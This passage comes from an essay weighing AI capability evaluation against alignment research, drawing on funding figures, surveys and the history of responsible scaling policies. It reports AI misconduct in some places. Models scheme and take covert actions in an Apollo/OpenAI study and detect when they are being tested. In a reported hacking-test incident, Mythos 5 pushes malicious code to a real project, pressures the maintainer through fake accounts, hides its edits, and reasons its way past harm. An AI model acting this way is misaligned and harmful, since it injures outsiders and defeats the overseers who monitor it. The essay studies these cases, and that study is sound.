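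Poor transfer to theory makes little difference to the average because few people work on theory. McAleese counts 504 full-time equivalents outside the three evaluation organisations, of whom 12 work on theory. If evaluators had instead spread across the rest of the field in the same proportions as the people already there, and *f* were 0.1 in theory and 0.9 everywhere else (both invented numbers), the average would be 0.88. This average would be misleading only if a theorist's work were worth far more than anyone else's.

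Motivation matters as well as skill. In an older forum argument about whether ordinary academic AI research helps with safety, the person who started it assumed that general research skills transfer fairly well. Another participant thought that people who weren't trying to solve the core problems of alignment would contribute little to them. Evaluators who took their jobs because they worry about catastrophic risk have an advantage over most academics, because in an alignment job they would be trying to solve those problems.

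### Evaluators who have already moved

Some of METR's researchers would barely have to change their work to do alignment research. METR's advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists alignment as one of three focus areas, alongside autonomy and the automation of AI research. In another advert, METR sought people to study how well models can get around monitoring, and whether a model capable of catastrophic harm would be likely to cause it. Researchers in AI control, which MATS groups with oversight, work on very similar questions.

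METR may also expect its researchers to be able to change topics. Its *Member of Technical Staff* listing merged separate research vacancies into one application for four streams of work, and marked the capabilities stream as "currently paused". If the people in that stream moved to the others and did well, that would be good evidence that the skills transfer. But METR may have paused only the hiring, and the single application may just be convenient.

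Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving both went back to alignment, but they had led alignment teams before they left. Their return suggests only that experienced researchers can keep the skill while doing other work. A better test would be whether engineers whose first safety job was in evaluation later did good alignment research. No public list of engineers who made that switch seems to exist, and such a list would leave out anyone who tried and failed.

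### Scientists who change topic

Economists have studied how readily scientists in other fields change direction, and how well they do afterwards. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Scientists can propose their own ideas to the NIH or respond to a request for work on a topic it has chosen. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to score how closely each request resembled each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare subjects. He then estimated how this similarity and the money on offer affected how likely a scientist was to apply, allowing for the competition each scientist could expect.

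Money was a weak incentive. Getting scientists to move one standard deviation further from their past work took a fourfold increase in funding, which the draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) puts at an extra $1 million a year. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

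One standard deviation is not very far. In an appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a closely related next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be an average one. Persuading the scientist to choose the HIV project over the dengue project would take the fourfold increase, although both test vaccines for viruses in the same animal.

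The comparison with biomedical science probably exaggerates how hard it is to change direction in AI safety. Biologists who change direction may need new equipment, and a single instrument can cost more than $100,000. An evaluator who moves to experimental alignment research can keep using much the same models, software and rented computers. Pay could be a bigger obstacle. METR advertised research jobs at about $286,000 to $503,000 a year, which a small alignment charity might struggle to match.

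Myers also measured whether scientists were willing to move, which has more to do with *p* than with *f*. Scientists who responded to the NIH's requests seem to have done well. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. But these scientists chose to apply, so their success doesn't show how well a reluctant scientist would have done.

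A study published in *Nature* in 2025 is more relevant to *f* because it examined the results of changing direction. It measured how far each new piece of work departed from the researcher's earlier work, and found that impact fell as that distance grew, an effect known as the "pivot penalty". A referee praised the study's data and broad applicability in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The referee also thought that the study covered too little of the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the effect.

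*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* measures a closely related effect by comparing the same researchers at different times. When they are one standard deviation more specialised, their papers have 25.7% more impact, measured by citations. The advantage shrinks as researchers gain experience, but specialising does no harm at any career stage in the study. If an evaluator who moved into alignment became one standard deviation less specialised, and if citations were a fair measure of value, *f* would fall from 1 to 1/1.257, or about 0.8.

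Scientists may also change topic because their work is going badly. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switch less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more afterwards. One explanation it offers is that young scientists leave a topic because they find it dull or too difficult to make progress in. If so, some of them would have done badly even if they had stayed.

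These penalties apply to an evaluator who moves to alignment today, but mostly not to what alignment lost when that person first took an evaluation job. Without evaluation jobs, a newcomer who joined METR in 2023 might have started in alignment instead and spent the same years becoming good at it, with no earlier specialism to give up. An experienced alignment researcher who left for METR had an *f* of about 1, and if anything the penalty applied to their new work in evaluation. A critic estimating what alignment lost should therefore use a higher *f* than a funder deciding whether to move evaluators to alignment now.

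### Wentworth's argument that most of the field avoids the hard problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in December 2024 that it matters little how well people can do most alignment research. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that the large majority of AI safety researchers were choosing problems because they were easy, whether or not humanity's survival depended on solving them. He compared the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. If he is right, most people leaving evaluation for alignment would also have chosen problems because they were easy.

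Wentworth thought the main cause was selection, which drives out newcomers like Alice in his story and keeps those like Bob. Funders add to the effect by supporting people who have something to show for their work. He thought AI companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt whichever safety thinker's views seem easiest to reconcile with that plan.

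He also thought that people flinch from hard problems before they have really tried to solve them. He imagined a researcher called Carol who wants to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She notices that tampering with the sensors people use to check on the AI may mean they never find out that anything is wrong, and training can't correct a fault nobody detects. For a few seconds she wonders whether one could manage without reliable sensors. She sees no way to begin, so she goes back to something easier and finds a reason why it is useful, perhaps that it will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the hard part.

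Wentworth believed that progress on the hard problems took roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He thought most newcomers, who came through university effective altruism clubs, fell short of that. After trying to train people, he decided that nothing could replace years of technical study. He proposed recruiting physicists, or people as capable, and keeping them mostly separate from the existing field.

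If Wentworth is right, *f* × *A* is small for nearly every evaluator. Most of them could do the tractable research well, but he thinks it has very little value. Few of them could help solve the hard problems, which would be very valuable. Evaluation would then have done alignment almost no harm, except by drawing away those few.

Wentworth took it as given that the field was avoiding the hard problems and linked to other posts that argued for it. His evidence about physicists was mostly his own experience and a theory conference called ILIAD, where people seemed to have ideas for how to approach these problems. People who attend a theory conference have already chosen this kind of work, so they are a poor guide to what physicists in general would do.

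One of ILIAD's organisers shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought it silly to dismiss so much research at once. The organiser considered work on debate and supervision vitally important, and thought that alarming demonstrations of what models can do probably influenced policy more than long theoretical essays. Theory might also arrive too late or fail, while more ordinary methods succeeded. The organiser quoted another researcher, who said that turning an idea into an experiment is one of the main ways to find out whether it is true, because people can easily fool themselves with a beautiful theory. If so, Bob's modest results are worth more than Wentworth allows, since an experiment can show Bob that he is wrong.

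A reader who agreed with Wentworth reported explaining several fatal obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers, nearly all of whom went on to do research that ignored those obstacles. The reader concluded, partly from what people chose to study, that most of the field did not understand the obstacles. Someone else replied that researchers in these areas understood them very well. Neither gave evidence that would settle the disagreement. Choosing an easier problem doesn't prove a lack of understanding, since a researcher might understand the hard problem but have no idea how to solve it.

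## Was alignment research a better use of an extra researcher?

Alignment research was probably the better use of someone who could do alignment theory, because so few people work on that. Nobody has shown that either kind of work was a clearly better use of most engineers. The comparison depends on whether alignment research produces working methods that companies adopt, and whether evaluation results lead anyone to make better decisions.

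### The case for alignment research

If an evaluation shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the risk stays the same until the developer adds a safeguard, restricts access or withdraws the model. A good alignment method makes the model itself safer, and any company can copy the method, even in a country whose government takes no interest in AI safety. Companies still have to adopt it, but that is easy when it requires as little as new training prompts, as in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

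Alignment theory is also much less crowded, with 12 people to evaluation's 100 in McAleese's count. In most fields each extra person adds less than the one before. A simple way to model this is to suppose that a field's output grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, *n*:

$$V = v \ln n, \qquad \frac{dV}{dn} = \frac{v}{n}$$

where *v* is the importance of the field. If theory and evaluation are equally important, one more theorist then adds about eight times as much as one more evaluator. But interpretability has 122 people, so by the same reasoning an extra evaluator adds slightly more than an extra interpretability researcher. The argument from neglect therefore supports theory, which few evaluators could have done, and gives little support to the experimental work that most of them would have done instead.

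The logarithm is an assumption that could be badly wrong for theory. The field may be small because good problems are rare, in which case a thirteenth theorist would add little.

Critics such as Quinn also argue that companies have their own reasons to build benchmarks. But companies have commercial reasons to do alignment research too, since customers want models that follow instructions. Habryka thinks commercial usefulness influences much of the safety work at Anthropic. The argument most strongly favors work that no company would pay for, which includes most alignment theory but also outside checks on the companies.

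Paul Christiano thought his theory group, ARC, might cut takeover risk by 0.4 percentage points, or 0.08 points for each of its five full-time researchers. As a rough comparison, 100 evaluators would have to cut the risk by 8 points to match that per person. In a June 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Beth Barnes suggested that the most basic precautions might lower the risk from something like 30% to 20%. To match ARC, the evaluators would need to be responsible for most of that drop.

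The comparison probably overstates ARC's impact per researcher, because ARC was hiring when Christiano made his estimate. If it took 20 researchers to achieve the same reduction, evaluators would have to cut the risk by only 2 points. All of these figures are individual people's guesses, and an average is weak evidence of what one more researcher would add.

### How METR expects evaluation to reduce risk

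Barnes set out METR's theory of change in the February 2026 argument about if-then commitments. METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, so that a catastrophe does not take the world by surprise. She thinks the world needs an independent body of experts with few conflicts of interest that explains the risks neutrally and leaves campaigning to others.

She gave examples of how this might help. Governments may one day become much more willing to act, and METR could help them respond sensibly. Its staff can review companies' safety measures and find problems the companies have missed. They can also make it more likely that companies disclose and properly analyse incidents in which a model misbehaves.

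Much of this value would come later, so it is hard to judge now. Most results will be out of date by the time a government wants them. METR's figures from March 2025, for example, were out of date within a year. METR's experience and reputation should last longer and may be what a government needs most in a crisis.

None of this requires companies to promise anything. Barnes thought METR's plan had always been broadly the same, though she admitted she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. Habryka, who had assessed both METR and Apollo for grants and talked to many people who were thinking of joining them, remembered the commitments as central. He was unsure how measuring time horizons made the world safer, although he thought helping people understand AI was generally good.

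METR's aims became more modest. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR originally thought about how to keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1%. By 2025 she no longer thought the world was close to doing that, and wanted to focus on simple measures, such as reading a sample of a model's reasoning to see whether it was planning to deceive anyone.

She also doubted the usual practice of testing a model just before release. By then the company has already paid for the model, its staff may be using it, and someone could steal it. She thought a test that delays a release could even do harm, because outsiders can't raise the alarm about a model they have never seen. She would prefer companies to assess the risk before training. If she is right, a good deal of early evaluation work came at the wrong point in a model's development.

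METR was short of staff more than money. Barnes complained in the same interview that it could not find even a senior software engineer. A suitable engineer who joined METR in 2025 may have filled a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, in which case evaluation gained nearly all of that person's work. An applicant competing with hundreds of others for a junior alignment post would have added much less to alignment.

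### If-then commitments from 2023 to 2026

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of the Responsible Scaling Policy. He has since described three aims: to get companies to work hard on preparing safeguards they had publicly said they would need, to let legislators later make those safeguards compulsory, and to help people agree on how dangerous models were by testing them against specific threats.

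Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim, but many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. The policy did have an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks.

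In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original plan had assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. In practice there was a wide grey area in which a company could neither call its model safe nor persuade anyone else that it was dangerous. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused at that stage would seem to be crying wolf.

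The next thresholds were harder still, because they seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements. A severe penalty for a bad result can thus make an evaluation less trustworthy, at least when the company facing the penalty also judges the result.

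On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals.

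Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not have honoured. They still worried that the company would set its own goals and judge its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

Some evidence suggests that the new goals motivate people. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so the goal was probably not trivial. But a company that chooses its own goals can avoid the most burdensome ones.

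The most important threshold was Anthropic's for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this judgement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current models. The day before the filing, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

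Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold called for ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and an outside review of the Risk Report, but it did not require a pause. On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive also proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

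Anthropic held back its models nine months after dropping its promise to do so. Supporters of if-then commitments can say that years of measuring capabilities prepared the company for this decision. Critics can reply that the decision relied on a forecast and the company's own discretion, without a failed test or a binding rule. Pausing general release also does little about models that speed up research inside the company, which is the danger this threshold is meant to address.

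### Did testing change what companies did?

Karnofsky disagreed with Habryka that the whole plan had failed. He agreed that political support for slowing AI was far weaker than he had hoped, but thought the policies had changed how Anthropic behaved.

His best example is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do what its developer has forbidden. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons much better than they would have without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, largely because the policy required strong protection. Many other teams then had to fit them into products, keep them cheap and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. A public goal made it easier to get everyone to cooperate.

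Karnofsky was unsure whether the result justified the effort. He was also less positive about security, where the policy increased investment but may have directed too much of it to protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and too little to ordinary precautions.

Habryka and Karnofsky disagree partly because they want different things from the plan. Habryka judges it by whether it slowed AI down, and it mostly had not. Karnofsky judges it by whether it made risks smaller than they would otherwise have been, and in at least one area it probably did. But even Karnofsky does not count weapons made by novices among the very worst dangers, so that example is weaker evidence about loss of control, the danger that worries METR most.

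This case is also weak evidence that independent evaluators are useful, since Anthropic's own staff decided that the company needed stronger safeguards. Clear cases of a company changing a decision because of an outsider's test are harder to find. An extra evaluator may have been more useful inside a company, where colleagues had to respond to the results, than at an organisation that could only publish them.

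### What the law requires

Company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to Williams and Freund. If evaluators helped make those laws possible, their work may have had more influence than companies' voluntary promises suggest.

California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic capabilities, which thresholds they use and what they do when a model crosses one. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds, and doesn't require an outside evaluator or a halt when a model crosses a threshold.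 A company could therefore comply with quite weak tests if it described them honestly.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 subject to agreed amendments, largely follows the Californian approach, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must define an acceptable level of risk and may proceed with a model only if they judge that it meets their criteria. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

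The AI Act is close to an if-then commitment with some legal force. Habryka counts it as direct regulation because companies have to comply immediately, whatever their models can do. That is true of the duty to test, but the duty to hold a model back depends on the test results. The Act's main weakness is that each company sets its own criteria.

Legislators might have passed similar laws without METR or Apollo. But in Karnofsky's experience, legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, and outside evaluators helped make testing normal. He also thinks no regulation has come close to demanding specific, ambitious safeguards. So far, the benefit is mostly that companies must disclose more and keep testing, which will help only if someone uses the information.

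### When a number looks more certain than it is

Evaluations can also mislead the people they are meant to inform. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, regards most forecasts of AI risk as guesses that look objective because they give a precise figure. He thinks they depend on so many adjustable assumptions that a forecaster can get almost any answer. He worries that safety evaluations will have the same problem, especially those meant to predict something as complicated as a model's effect on the economy or on science. He recommends keeping tests simple, because every arbitrary choice gives testers another chance to get the result they want.

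METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this worry is reasonable. The three figures differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated cheating, so a newspaper that printed only one would have misled its readers. METR warned against relying on any of them, so it is less to blame than people who repeat its numbers.

Ngo expects new products, demonstrations and accidents will usually do more than evaluations to make people act. He also thinks tests of automated AI research will worry only those who already believe AI could be catastrophic. Anthropic's announcements in November count somewhat against the second point, because investors read about the research threshold in a stock-market filing. But Anthropic's leaders had already believed in the danger for years.

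### What alignment research had delivered by 2026

Companies began to use alignment methods in arguing that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the known forms of misalignment would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. It supports the last claim partly with an alignment assessment and partly with an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models.

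Anthropic expects that a developer can at first rely heavily on its models being incapable of sabotage, but will later need evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Capability tests offer less reassurance as models improve, because a very capable model can do almost anything they test for. Alignment research therefore becomes more valuable relative to capability evaluation as the danger grows. Anthropic also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the alignment evidence too.

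Interpretability has achieved less than many people hoped. Arb Research's list of work for 2025 includes a Google DeepMind report of negative results with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders are a popular method for splitting a model's activity into recognisable concepts. DeepMind's interpretability team made the method a lower priority, and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering a model.

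Some researchers have turned to what Arb Research calls pragmatic interpretability. They use simpler tools, such as probes that read a particular signal from a model's activity, to solve immediate problems like detecting a hidden goal. This work may prove more useful than seeking a complete explanation of a model, which nobody can produce.

This history suggests that alignment research lost less from the hiring of evaluators in 2023 and 2024 than one would otherwise estimate. Interpretability was then the largest topic at MATS, so a newcomer who turned down an evaluation job might well have spent two years on sparse autoencoders. That work would have had some value, since a field needs to learn which methods fail, but the field would probably have learned this without one more person.

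In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes called interpretability "somewhat overrated". She thought it useful and promising in several ways, but doubted that it deserved such high investment. Her view calls for some caution because she heads an evaluation organisation, which competes with interpretability groups for staff. But she did not claim that evaluation was better than alignment research in general. She was most excited about getting the best known alignment techniques into the models that companies sell, and about research into new directions.

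Some safety researchers join AI companies because they think their work requires the newest models. Barnes also argued that, if they are right, what they can do now is a small part of what they will be able to do with later models. They might therefore do better to gain time for that later research, possibly by working on evaluations. AI agents can now do some alignment research cheaply, which supports her point about later models. But evaluations gain time only if they persuade companies to wait.

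Habryka would rather move people out of technical work. His view is a reason to doubt that either *A* or *E* was large, but it doesn't help us tell which was larger.

### What surveys of researchers show

The newest survey somewhat supports Habryka's low opinion of extra technical research. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk agreed to share their answers to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, 58 of them chose up to three from a list of 14. Advocacy and policy came first, while technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15%, or about nine people.

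Respondents also leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2. But those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more. The result for technical research covers the field as a whole, so it doesn't show that respondents favoured evaluation over alignment. In memos written for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that current evaluation practices were necessary but insufficient, and disagreed about how well alignment was going.

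One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike and who, by the critic's estimate, represented about 30% of thinking in the field. Some of those invited had also read memos arguing for particular priorities before they answered. The organisers accepted that this could have had some effect but thought the critic exaggerated it.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, compared evaluation with alignment more directly. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded. Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. An area's "promise" is its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score.

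| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 7–8 |
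| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 | 9 |

The last row is a proposal to supervise a model with help from its earlier versions. O'Brien and colleagues counted six tests for dangerous capabilities among the ten highest-ranked areas, though one of these was the test for deception and scheming, which is largely alignment work. Interpretability ranked 13th.

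The ranking is fragile because only three people rated tests for weapons. If one of them had scored the tests' importance two points lower, the tests would have ranked below interpretability. Respondents also chose which topics to rate, so many of those who rated evaluations probably worked on them.

The definitions matter even more. Research counted as important if it would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, a threshold far below the catastrophes alignment theorists have in mind. The two-year limit also put slow work at a disadvantage. Research on getting a model to reveal what it knows scored nearly as high for importance as research on finding hidden capabilities, and ranked lower overall mainly because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A funder with more money and patience might reasonably prefer the research on getting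 models to reveal what they know.

Interpretability did better in McLean (2024), *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Six experts named it among the most promising directions and two spoke against it. Four named testing models from the outside, and four named governance. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews left out some of the people most likely to favour theory.

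Two of the experts, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, thought the field should do more outside testing relative to interpretability. Cotra, who later joined METR, thought such tests might provide up to 85% of what was needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that might not come in time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that only interpretability could reliably rule out deception. DeepMind's disappointing results have since made Cotra's doubts about interpretability look justified. But recent models are getting better at recognising tests, and the more often they do, the less anyone can learn from their behaviour alone.

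## Does evaluation work feed back into alignment research?

Evaluators help alignment research by testing whether alignment methods work and by finding failures for alignment researchers to study. The UK's evaluation institute also funds alignment projects. The simplest version of the opportunity-cost argument leaves out this help. In the formula, *S* represents it, and a larger *S* means a smaller net loss from each evaluation job.

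Much of the help comes from tests of how models tend to behave, which a critic could fairly call alignment research already. Reclassifying the people who run those tests as alignment researchers while also crediting their work to *S* would be double counting.

### Testing a method for reducing deception

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied whether training could stop a model from scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the training, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built training environments.

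Nobody can observe a secret goal directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, even if other instructions encourage them. They also require the model to report any violations, and to refuse and alert someone when it can't comply.

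A model may learn to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. To check for this, different researchers independently built more than 180 test environments across 26 evaluations, using different methods. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Researchers on the same project also found a reason to doubt this result. After the training, the models were more likely to detect that they were being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common. Inserting such thoughts made covert actions rarer.

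In a separate OpenAI test using conversations typical of ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the methods differ, and OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the results differ. But we would expect this pattern if the model behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

Without a good test, an alignment researcher can't tell whether a new training method works. Scheming makes this harder than usual, because a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it. Apollo's contribution was therefore a large part of the research. OpenAI could have built its own tests, and later said it was expanding its team to do more of this work, so *S* should include only what Apollo added beyond that. Apollo had been studying deception since 2023 and probably built the tests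 sooner and better than OpenAI would have.

### A hacking test that exposed misalignment

The Apollo study began as research on misalignment. A dangerous capability test at UK AISI is stronger evidence that evaluation work feeds back into alignment research, because it became alignment research by accident.

In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran seven models 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off, to see the most the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol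 took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

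During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue from it, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would hurt anyone.

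With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model carry on, and they call this motivated reasoning. They hypothesise that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they knew too little about how Anthropic trained the model to test this.

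To see how common the problem was, they built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs.

These results give alignment researchers a well-defined problem, which is to explain why a model that gives the right answer about harm when asked does not act on it in the middle of a long task. They also matter for oversight. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it sound acceptable.

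The institute can't take full credit for the discovery. Some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute also exposed real people to an attack, and said that only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome in several cases. Other tests revealed similar behaviour around the same time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Someone would therefore have found the problem without UK AISI, though perhaps without studying the causes as thoroughly. An outside evaluator also helped indirectly with Anthropic's fourth case. While collecting material for METR to review, the company noticed a set of transcripts that its first search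 had missed.

### An evaluation institute that funds alignment research

UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.

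The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

Many of the projects bring in people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the mathematics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

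£27 million is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year. If an alignment researcher costs £150,000 a year including computing (an invented but plausible figure), £27 million would pay for 180 years of one researcher's work. Based on the estimates from METR's staff list, evaluation may have drawn 10 to 45 people from the rest of technical safety. Forty-five researchers would need four years to do that much work, and ten would need 18.

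The comparison may overstate the fund's contribution. Many of the grantees are new to alignment, so a year of their time may at first be worth less than an experienced researcher's. Anthropic, OpenAI and the charitable backers might have spent their share on alignment anyway. A government could also have created such a fund without employing any evaluators, but the institute already employed Geoffrey Irving and other alignment researchers who could judge the applications. Even if only a quarter of the money is new to alignment, that quarter would pay for 45 years of work.

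METR and Apollo have nothing comparable, so this part of *S* belongs almost entirely to one institute.

### How METR and Apollo have changed direction

Both organisations have moved towards studying misalignment, though Apollo started closer to it. In March 2025, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025) presented Apollo's tests of whether models could scheme at all. To scheme, a model needs a goal it will pursue, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to work out that deception would help. Six months later, Apollo and OpenAI published their attempt to train models not to scheme. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the work is urgent because he thinks researchers have a limited period in which models can scheme but cannot yet hide it completely.

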